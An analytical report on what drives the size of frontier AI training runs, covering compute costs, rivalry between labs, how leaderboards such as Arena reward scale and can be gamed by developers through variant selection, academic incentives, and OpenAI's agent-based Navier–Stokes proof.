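The main reason was price. Until about September 2024, labs typically put 100 times as much compute into pretraining as into post-training. Then the methods behind reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million. The lab could also use the new methods to reach the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining. These are round numbers based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark, but the difference is so large that more precise figures would hardly change the conclusion.

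OpenAI might have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 or larger, but it lacked the chips. You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. You said that tying up about half of the company's chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", because the company also needed them for customers and experiments. The interviewer in the Stratechery conversation also suggested that early difficulties with Nvidia's new hardware had made it harder to release very large models on time, and Brockman seemed to agree.

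OpenAI was also short of time. A larger model takes longer to post-train because it produces its practice attempts more slowly and at greater cost, and the lab has to repeat many experiments at the new size. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023. In this case competition seems to have made the run smaller, because it gave OpenAI a reason to release something better soon, and the quickest way to do that was to train a smaller model and post-train it more heavily.

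SpaceXAI's training run for Grok 4 set a record for size, but the model was not markedly better than smaller ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the company had relied on brute force. "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," he told Transformer.

Labs couldn't keep getting cheap gains from post-training. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pretraining compute matches pretraining in eight months, and enlarging it further becomes expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Astra confirmed this a year later. According to the newsletter Last Week in AI, OpenAI had an even more ambitious run in mind but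 held it back under its own safety rules.

### Where the rest of the compute went

The record run grew 1.9-fold in 14 months, but total compute grew much faster. Epoch AI measures total compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. OpenAI had about 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, about a 17-fold increase in two years. Its data centers' electrical capacity rose about 9.5-fold over the same period, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. The rest of the increase came from newer chips that do more computation per watt.

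The 100,000 Blackwell chips used to train Astra were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or a seventh of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI had more by the time it released the model. Its chips are in different places, which makes it harder to use them all at once, but the company was clearly not putting everything it had into one run.

SpaceXAI held the record for the largest training run, even though it had the least compute of five labs. At the end of 2025 it had about 615,000 H100-equivalents, while Google DeepMind had 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million and Meta's frontier lab 1 million, and OpenAI also had more than SpaceXAI.

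Much of the new compute goes to serving customers, who used about half of OpenAI's in 2025. Most of the rest goes to experiments rather than final training runs, as Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. Of the three, MiniMax spent the largest share of its R&D compute budget on final runs, 23%, but without its Hailuo video models the share is about 12%, close to the other two. The 12% is slightly too low because the researchers could subtract Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments behind them.

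If final training runs take 10% of a lab's R&D compute budget, as OpenAI's did in 2024, the lab can double the size of those runs by adding 10% to the budget. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise by about 80% in 2025. The increase could have paid for a much larger GPT-5, so money alone doesn't explain why the run shrank. OpenAI expected to learn more from experiments than it would gain from a larger model it didn't yet know how to train well, and it couldn't free enough chips at once to do both.

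### How much of the growth comes from rivalry

Higher spending explains more of the growth in training compute than cheaper chips do. Epoch AI's dashboard shows that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying that by the 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and better value for one quarter, though the split is approximate because the two trends cover different years. If labs had kept their training budgets constant, better chips alone would have increased training compute about sevenfold in five years, whereas fivefold annual growth would increase it about 3,000-fold. In 2026 labs kept buying even as the price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30%, as Epoch AI reported in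 May.

Customer demand explains total compute better than it explains the size of training runs. Training compute was already growing quickly in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT gave the labs a mass market. Since then, revenue has helped pay for chips, and demand in 2026 has been very high. But serving customers takes chips that could be used for training, and small models are cheaper to serve. In 2025 both effects favored smaller training runs. A lab that cared only about existing customers would mostly buy compute for inference.

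Expected returns fit the history of training runs better than rivalry alone, which doesn't predict the order in which labs shifted their spending. Labs enlarged pretraining while it was the best-understood way to improve a model, moved money to post-training when that became cheaper, and returned to larger runs when further gains from post-training became more expensive.

Expected returns are hard to separate from rivalry because much of the return comes from being ahead. Mertens and colleagues conclude from their data on 809 models that a lab is unlikely to keep its lead without access to rapidly expanding compute, and that this helps explain the race to build infrastructure. Their explanation depends on labs wanting to lead as well as on what compute does for a model.

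*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* describes how investors in January 2025 took R1's low cost as news about the demand for compute and revalued the whole supply chain, from chip vendors to companies financing data centers. If OpenAI had wanted only to reach a certain level of ability, R1 would have been a reason to buy less compute. Instead, its compute more than quadrupled that year, which rules out that simpler explanation. A lab would do this if it wanted to stay ahead of DeepSeek, but also if every improvement opened up new work that customers would pay for.

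The timing of launches looks like more direct evidence of rivalry. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's release. Launches are so frequent that some will fall close together by chance. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) puts the typical time between a leading lab's advances on a set of benchmarks at 2.57 to 4.75 months. If five labs each launched a model at random every 3.5 months on average, the chance that at least one of the other four would follow any given launch would be 23% within a week and 68% within a month. Three of the four would follow within a week only about once in a thousand launches. The announcements in the week of Astra's release therefore look deliberately timed, unless the updates were smaller than the advances this calculation assumes.

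Even if labs deliberately timed their announcements around rivals' launches, this would not show that those launches affect the size of training runs. A lab can bring an announcement forward by a few days, but a larger training run takes months, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Any effect of a rival's launch on the size of runs would appear long afterward and be hard to separate from the effects of other events.

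Researchers could look for that delayed effect by measuring each lab's chip orders and training runs six months to two years after a rival did better than expected, and comparing them with the lab's own earlier trend. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) already includes a calendar of 29 launches by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, which it uses to study share prices. Stocks that usually move with AI news beat those that don't by 1.7 percentage points from a launch to five trading days after it. No published study seems to have used such a calendar to see how the labs themselves respond.

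When a rival's very large model turns out well, a lab learns both that it has fallen behind and that large models are worth building. Either could lead it to spend more, so separating the two effects requires a case where only one is present. Anthropic's lead in coding in 2025 came close, since it put pressure on OpenAI without suggesting that larger runs were the answer, and OpenAI responded by shipping sooner. That is only one case, but the run that OpenAI held back could provide another, because it eased the pressure on other labs without giving them a new reason to think larger models were a bad investment. If those labs now train smaller models than they had planned, they were probably responding to OpenAI, whereas if they keep to their plans, they probably expect the larger runs to pay for themselves. Checking this would require knowing what they had planned, and labs rarely publish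 even the size of their finished runs.

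## How benchmarks and leaderboards reward scale

Labs that keep the size of their training runs secret still publish benchmark scores when they launch a model. Leaderboards rank models by these scores, and a high rank can bring a lab attention, users and job applicants. Larger runs raise scores, as the data on 809 models showed, so leaderboards give labs a reason to pay for them. They also give labs a reason to tune a model to the test, or to try many versions and keep whichever happens to score highest, neither of which requires a larger run.

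### From answers to a rank

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same questions, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 software engineering tasks, so a model that completes 396 of them scores 79.2%. Other models' results can affect its rank but not its score. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, a larger training run can improve the score very little.

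A voting arena works without an answer key. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a user types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. By May 2025 the site had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena (2025). It converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the chance that one competitor beats another:

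P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. Arena's software finds the ratings under which users' votes are most probable. Two models can be compared even if users never voted between them, because they have opponents in common.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's first-ranked model beat its 20th-ranked model 58% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a rating gap of about 56 points, since 1/(1 + 10^(−56/400)) ≈ 0.58. The 19 places between the two models were therefore roughly 3 points apart on average. A 3-point lead means winning about 504 votes in 1,000, which is enough to move a model up a place even though no user would notice the difference.

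Only the gaps between arena ratings affect how often one model beats another. If every lab improved its model by the same amount, their win rates against each other would stay the same. An arena therefore has no maximum score, and its reward depends from the start on how a lab's model compares with its rivals.

### What first place costs

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, used economics to compare what leaderboards reward with what users of models want. They treated a leaderboard as a consumer that benefits only from a model's rank, so extra accuracy adds no benefit until the model overtakes the next one. For users, the benefit rises smoothly with accuracy. Users also care about a model's size, energy use, training time and speed, which a typical leaderboard ignores.

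In one example, a simple word-counting method scores 78% on a task, an older neural network scores 81%, and the best model scores 92%. A lightweight model that scores 85% might suit many users well, but the leaderboard gives developers little reason to build it.

Leaderboard rankings favor larger training runs near the top. If the leader on a test like MMLU-Pro scores 85%, a lab at 84% would need 25% to 45% more compute to tie. This range comes from two estimates based on Mertens and colleagues' data, in which ten times more compute adds 0.47 or 0.79 to the log-odds of the score. If the lab's last run cost $100 million, the extra compute would cost $25 million to $45 million and yield one more right answer per hundred questions. Few customers would pay that much for the extra answer, but the lab would also tie for first place, and its score doesn't account for the cost.

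A lab at 75% would need 6 to 23 times more compute to catch the same leader. Doubling its compute would raise its score to 78% or 79%, which users would notice far more than the other lab's one-point gain, but it might not overtake anyone. Rewarding rank alone therefore gives the strongest incentive to scale to the labs that already have the largest runs.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky described the academic leaderboards of 2020, and they didn't think leaderboards were the only incentive. Developers were already building models that were cheaper to run because users wanted them. DistilBERT, for example, was 40% smaller than the model it imitated and kept 97% of its ability. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument also applies to any way of gaining the extra point, including more compute. To raise its rank, a lab will choose more compute only if it has no cheaper option.

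### A contest with diminishing returns

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, put the cost back in. In their model, each lab chooses how much to invest in several kinds of ability, such as math and coding, and receives:

payoff = average win rate against rivals − cost of investment

The win rate depends on the gap between the two labs' abilities, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. A production function, which can differ between labs, converts investment into ability. Investment here means anything that costs money and improves a model, so the theory doesn't distinguish a larger training run from better data or more staff.

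The outcome depends on whether returns to investment diminish. Suppose first that they don't, and each unit of investment adds one unit of ability. A unit costs 0.1, on a scale where winning every vote is worth 1. A lab's chance of winning a vote is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is its ability minus its rival's. If two labs invest equally, each wins half the votes. Either could then invest in one more unit and win 73%, a gain of 0.23 for a cost of 0.1, so neither wants to stay level.

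A lab won't settle for second place either. If it invests nothing, its rival does best by investing about 2.1 units, which wins 89% of the votes and leaves the first lab with a payoff of 0.11. But the first lab could then raise its payoff to 0.47 by investing 4.1 units and winning 89% of the votes itself. Raman and colleagues prove that no pair of fixed investments is stable under these conditions, because one lab can always gain by changing its own. The same is true whenever a small lead wins enough votes relative to its cost. The extreme case is Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's staircase, where the slightest lead wins everything. The value of the votes still limits spending, since investing 10 units would cost as much as winning every vote is worth.

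If returns instead diminish, so that ability = ln(1 + investment), both labs settle at 1.5 units. Each spends 0.15 and still wins half the votes. Both would do better if neither invested, as in the two-lab table at the start of this report, but the contest does have an equilibrium.

Compute has diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase adds about the same amount to the log-odds of a score. Labs that wanted a good win rate would therefore eventually find further scaling too expensive. Labs that cared only about being first might not, because a tiny lead would be worth as much to them as a large one.

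The model also predicts when labs will specialize. In one example, two labs compete in two equally important categories, and each is four times as productive as its rival in one of them. Each lab invests only in its stronger category, winning two thirds of the votes there and one third in the other. If the labs are equally good at everything, they can end up with identical AI models.

Raman and colleagues studied Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026, and found that some developers' strengths and weaknesses in particular categories lasted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer did better in every quarter than its overall strength would predict, or worse in every quarter. Cohere, a Canadian developer, did better than expected in creative writing throughout, and Anthropic did worse than expected on English prompts.

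Developers also improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. When a developer replaced its best model, being an extra 10 points behind the category leader was associated with an extra 4.8 points of improvement. A rating that was low partly because of bad luck would tend to rise anyway, but the researchers estimate that this effect would account for only about 1 point, and they corrected for it.

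As a result, the top of the leaderboard has become crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models, models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the text. Usage also spread out, as the effective number of developers (a count that gives more weight to those with larger shares) rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. A model 150 points behind beats the leader only 30% of the time, so many customers were evidently content with a model other than the top-ranked one.

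None of this proves that leaderboards caused the crowding, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. Labs might catch up in their weak categories because customers complain, or because copying a rival is easier than inventing something. But crowding lets a lab gain more from a small improvement. When models are only 3 points apart, a bit of tuning can move a model up several places.

### Climbing without a larger run

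On November 14, 2024, an experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on Arena. OpenAI took it back on November 20 with a new version of GPT-4o, and Google regained it a day later with another Gemini. Frontier training runs take months, so both labs must have had other versions ready rather than training larger models in response.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) take such quick changes at the top as a sign that developers were testing several versions at once. Their audit of Arena covers 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The team also collected about 5,800 live matchups in early 2025 to look for unreleased models under false names. They found 10 from Google, none from academic labs, and 27 from Meta in the weeks before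 it launched Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

Arena let developers test variants of a model privately, without having to publish the scores. A developer could submit many versions, see which one voters preferred and release only that one. With Llama 4, however, the version Meta released to the public was not the one that had ranked so well. The programmer Simon Willison describes the scandal that followed when this became known.

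Testing variants also gives developers data, because those that serve their own models can keep every prompt Arena users send those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Old prompts are useful because some recur. In one sample from December 2024, 7.3% of the prompts appeared again word for word in January.

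To measure how much Arena data helps, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times with the same number of training steps, varying only the share of Arena data. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
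| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled without any extra training compute, while the score on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly. The model had become better at giving answers to Arena prompts that the judge rated higher, but its knowledge had not increased.

Arena's operators dispute much of the paper. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they point out that the experiment used an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, with no human votes, so it can't show a doubling of anyone's win rate on Arena. The objection is fair, because going from 23.5% to 49.9% is a gain of about 205 points by the Bradley–Terry formula, several times the distance from 20th place to first. Leading labs can't expect anything like that from data they have presumably been using for years. The experiment still shows that the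 choice of training data can change a ranking while compute stays the same.

LMArena also denies favoring anyone. It says that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. If so, the large labs gained more because they had more models to submit.

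Users had noticed that a model's rank did not always match its quality. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, considered Claude 3.5 one of the strongest models for everyday use, although it ranked much lower on Arena, where some small models with little knowledge of the world were near the top. If small models can rank near the top, a high rank is weak evidence of a large training run.

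### The luckiest of 27

A developer that tests many variants and publishes the highest rating is selecting partly for luck. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good. Each one's measured rating is its true rating plus a random error, because only a limited number of people voted on it. The largest of 27 such errors is on average 2.0 standard errors above zero, so the published rating would be too high by about that much.

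With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. One rating point changes the win rate by 0.14 percentage points, so the standard error is about 6 rating points. The best of 27 variants would then look about 13 points better than it was, enough to move it up four places if adjacent models are 3 points apart. Testing 270 variants would raise the expected gain from luck only from about 2 standard errors to 2.8, so adding more variants soon makes little difference.

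Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and found much larger gains, giving about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. These figures are inconsistent, since more variants should produce a larger gain. The first implies that the variants' ratings had a standard deviation of about 65 points, the second about 27. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and puts the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the calculation above. LMArena calls a boost of this size minimal. It does reflect a minimal difference in quality, but near the top of the leaderboard it could move a model up three or four places.

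The effect also fades. The excess falls by half once Arena has collected as many votes after launch as it did before. After the dispute, LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the model's rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. But the developer may already have announced the model's rank by then.

Singh and colleagues also ran real tests. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to Arena, which rated one at 1,069 and the other at 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence of a difference. That was correct, since the models were identical, but the leaderboard still ranked them several places apart. In a second test, they submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release.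 These came out 38 points and nine models apart. That gap is more than twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflected a real difference in what voters liked. New votes don't remove a real difference, so a lab gains more from choosing among different versions than from submitting copies.

Fixed benchmarks have the same problem even when nobody submits extra variants. When many models are compared, the top score is likely to be partly due to luck in which questions were included. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of this effect in *SOTA or Luck?*. They repeatedly draw a smaller sample of the tasks, rank the models again, and measure how much the winner's score on that sample exceeds its score on the full set. They then scale the result to the size of the full benchmark.

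Two leaders tied at 79.2% among the 173 SWE-bench Verified entries in the researchers' data, and the researchers estimate that luck raised this score by 0.9 percentage points. Each leader came first in only about 30% of the new samples, and the third-placed entry did so in 26%. The benchmark couldn't reliably rank the entries within a top group of 13. The effect of luck shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it to 0.1 points would take 81 times as many tasks, or about 40,000.

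The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. The small gains aren't meaningless, because the previous record holder had probably been lucky too, so some of the luck cancels when we subtract one record from the other. But a lab that paid for a larger training run to gain half a point could easily have lost to a rival that got luckier with the tasks. Some entries also include software that helps the model search files and run tests, which a lab can improve without training anything.

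Hays and colleagues studied what happens when labs publicly enter near-identical models. Each copy receives its own votes and so has its own chance of a lucky rating. If ten labs each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first, but a lab that enters five copies raises its chance to 5 in 14, or 36%. In simulations based on Arena's ratings from January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The gains were larger in categories with fewer votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that even copies of other developers' models can change the order.

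Hays and colleagues propose removing the incentive to enter copies of a model by having each lab rank its own models in advance. Arena would then lower the score of any model that did better than one its developer had ranked above it. Entering a second copy would no longer help, because the lab would already have ranked one copy above the other. The rule would make rankings more accurate, but it could also make scale more attractive, because a lab that can't climb by entering copies has to improve its model, and a larger training run is one way to do that.

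### Do labs plan training runs around rankings?

The best public evidence that executives care about rank comes from OpenAI. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LMArena (Low, 2025). In an internal memo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then declared a "code red" and wrote that OpenAI "should be at the top" of leaderboards like LMArena, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

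The memo's orders had little to do with training larger models. Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality* reports that Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personal, and to answer a wider range of questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, far too soon to have planned and trained a new frontier model in response. Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told journalists the model was not a direct result of the code red. OpenAI had other reasons to worry, since Anthropic had moved slightly ahead among corporate customers.

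No lab is publicly known to have chosen the size of a training run to win a ranking, but this is only weak evidence that none has, since such a decision could easily stay secret. There is some evidence that scale helps a model rank higher. GPT-4.5, which took a very large training run, reached the top of Arena on March 4, 2025, the same day as Grok 3. But OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it is unlikely to have done if ranking high on Arena were its main reason for building large models.

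Leaderboards most plausibly affect decisions that are already close. The prospect of first place might persuade a lab to make a planned training run 30% larger. It is much less likely to justify a tenfold increase, because the lead might last only a few days and a rival might take it by tuning an existing model. A lab would need to expect much more from a run of that size, such as new abilities it can sell. To gain the last few points on a leaderboard, labs have good reason to first try tuning a model or selecting the best of several versions, since these take less time and a lab finishing a new model usually has several versions anyway.

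Those cheaper methods have limits. Testing more variants soon stops helping, and if every lab does it, the advantages largely cancel out. A lab that has run out of such methods but still wants to be first may then turn to a larger training run. If every lab kept its runs at today's size, leaderboards would still have a first place, and labs could compete for it with better data and methods. But a lab that stopped scaling alone could not be sure of keeping its rank.

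## Publication, reputation and hiring

AI researchers rate one another, and they want to publish papers, make discoveries and work somewhere with good resources. All of this takes compute, so a lab that wants good researchers has to provide it. But researchers need much of that compute to run experiments or finished models, and a lab can supply it without training a larger model.

### What reviewers ask for

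AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where a few experts review each paper. In some fields, reviewers want new methods compared with the strongest models available. For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer scientists about how they use leaderboards. All three who worked in natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models, said reviewers expected such comparisons. The two in human–computer interaction felt no such pressure, because their field accepts papers that use older models. The two in systems and privacy didn't feel it either, because their reviewers care more about proofs and privacy guarantees. One participant said reviewers sometimes asked why a paper hadn't used a larger model, although academic researchers couldn't afford the compute.

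The split between fields is unlikely to be pure chance. All three NLP researchers reported the pressure and none of the other five participants did, which would happen once in 56 times if the three reports were spread at random among the eight. But eight interviews can't show how common the pressure is. Sadeghi and colleagues recruited through one university department and by referral, and all the participants were students or postdocs. Even in a random sample, three out of three NLP researchers would report the pressure 5% of the time if only 37% of the field felt it.

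When reviewers ask for a comparison with a large model, the researcher has to run an existing model, or perhaps fine-tune it, but doesn't have to train a new one. These requests therefore mostly create customers for the labs that already have such models. They can affect a lab's own training runs only indirectly, by leading researchers to regard the largest models as the standard.

There is better evidence that the field prizes performance. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read more than 3,500 sentences and noted every quality presented as a merit. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and efficiency in 84%. But only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency (about 13) valued using few resources. More often, efficiency meant handling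 a larger model or more data with the same resources.

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, a 2022 paper on what AI research values, describes a feedback loop. Researchers reward performance, better performance often takes a larger model, and the result sets the direction for later researchers. The loop is plausible, but Birhane and colleagues' data can't confirm it. They didn't compare the famous papers they studied with obscure ones, which may have praised performance just as often, and their sample ends before GPT-3.

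### The gap between universities and companies

Few universities can compete for the best results. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson studied who held the record on 20 AI benchmarks. Companies, alone or with university partners, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the huge resources behind deep learning were pricing academics out.

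The gap has since become enormous. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examines the hardware reported in 13,921 papers from three NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. In 2025 the median paper that gave enough detail used chips with a combined peak speed of about 1.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, equal to four Nvidia A100s. The 100,000 chips that OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra had a combined peak speed about 200,000 times higher. The median would be lower without papers from companies, which tend to report more powerful hardware.

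Peer review at ICLR does not appear to reward compute strongly. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared accepted papers with 613 rejected or withdrawn ones at ICLR, the only conference in their study that publishes its rejections. The accepted papers used more GPUs on average, but the two distributions were very similar. Hao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that greater compute makes publication at a top venue more likely, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

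Even a clear difference could have other causes. *PaperScorer* (2026) reports that a simple statistical model could predict ICLR's decisions with 61% accuracy from features of the text, and that a paper's length was the strongest predictor. Longer papers may contain more experiments, which take more compute, or they may come from larger and more experienced teams.

Chen and colleagues have the newest data on citations. They measured each paper's hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their theoretical speed, then compared papers, controlling for topic, year, conference and team size. The table shows the average difference associated with ten times more hardware. The citation figures cover papers from 2020 to 2023, because newer ones have had less time to be cited.

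| Measure of influence | Difference with ten times more hardware |
|---|---|
| Citation rank among NLP papers on the same topic from the same year | +3.5 percentile points |
| Citation rank by OpenAlex, a database covering all fields | +1.3 percentile points (not statistically significant) |
| Chance of being among the most-cited 10% | +3.8 percentage points |
| Chance of winning a paper award | +0.9 percentage points (not quite significant) |

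Ten times more hardware would move a paper from the middle of the citation ranking to a little above it. Adding hardware to the statistical model explained only another 0.4% of the variation in citation rank. In each year studied, the best-equipped fifth of papers had 84–90% of the hardware but only 27–32% of the citations.

These estimates may be too low, because papers are a poor record of the compute behind them. When Hao and colleagues surveyed first authors, 46% of those whose answers they could check had used more GPUs than their papers said. Random errors of this kind tend to make a relationship look weaker than it is. But the estimates could instead be too high, because well-known teams may have both more chips and more readers. When Chen and colleagues also allowed for the authors' earlier citations and institutions, the 3.1-point difference in the papers they could check fell to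 2.7.

Citation rank and awards by definition depend on how a paper compares with others, and acceptance partly does too, since a selective conference rejects most papers. But all of this evidence is correlational, and it comes from projects that mostly used eight chips or fewer. It gives a university group little reason to expect that more compute alone would make its work influential, and it can't show how much prestige a frontier lab gains from a run on 100,000 chips.

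### "The Bitter Lesson"

Frontier labs don't need a conference to accept their models, but their researchers have strong views about what kind of research succeeds. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known argument for scale, reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of computation had been the most effective by a large margin.

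Sutton argues that a research project is usually too short for the available compute to change much, so researchers try to improve their systems by building in human knowledge. This helps at first, but chips keep getting cheaper, and within a few years a general method that can use much more computation overtakes the specialized one. His two main examples of such methods are search and learning. In chess, researchers had tried to program in human understanding of the game, but a program using massive search beat the world champion in 1997. He called the lesson bitter because researchers were so personally invested in the methods that lost.

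The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, objecting that human ingenuity still played a part. Convolutional networks, which made modern image recognition possible, work well partly because their designers built in the idea that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks also doubted that chips would keep improving as they had. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepted the historical pattern but asked how far it extends. Some problems may not resemble search or learning closely enough, and current models may run into diminishing returns.

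Gundlach and colleagues' results partly support both Sutton and Brooks. People had to invent the transformer, but its advantage grew with the size of the training run.

Sutton's essay is also a weaker argument for large budgets than it may seem. It advises researchers to choose methods that will benefit as compute gets cheaper, and a lab can follow that advice without spending more each year. By raising their spending instead of waiting for chips to improve, labs got results sooner, which matters most to a lab that expects a rival to get there first.

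Nobody seems to have measured whether the essay changed any lab's budget. Researchers who had already seen scaling work may have liked it because it matched their views. The essay is better evidence of what many researchers admire than of why executives approve a particular training run.

### Scientific firsts

A lab that keeps its methods secret can't earn much respect by publishing them, but it can show what its models do by launching them or using them to solve a famous problem. Mathematics is particularly suitable because outsiders can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that found it.

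On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the proof shows that they allow a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force to reach infinite speed in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how its AI agents solved the problem. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28 and was impressed by its results. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, so they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without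 viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

The rumor turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Quanta Magazine reports that they announced their own results 12 hours before OpenAI did. These included a solution to a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster said OpenAI had taken up Navier–Stokes after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied seeing any of their work. It acknowledged that they were first to solve their version of the Euler problem and said it had offered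 them a joint announcement.

The two sides also disagreed about what happened in private talks before the announcements. Buckmaster said that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had wanted Alpöge left off a paper about the Navier–Stokes result. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denied trying to take credit away from Alpöge and apologized for one remark. Buckmaster said the work with Alpöge was a personal collaboration with no official involvement by Anthropic. He would have preferred, he said, to spend weeks making the proofs readable before releasing them.

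The reward for proving a theorem depends almost entirely on being first, since a second proof brings much less fame. OpenAI's account is also unusually direct evidence that competition can affect how a lab allocates compute. The company gives two reasons for starting the effort, the rumor and how much better its new model was. Within days it had thousands of agents at work.

That effort used inference, though, and surprisingly little of it. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $5.7 million an hour, so the solution may have cost no more than an hour or two of that spending.

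The operation count gives a similar picture. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, but if it used a trillion parameters for each token, at 2 FLOP per parameter, the total would be:

2 × 10¹² × (130 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP

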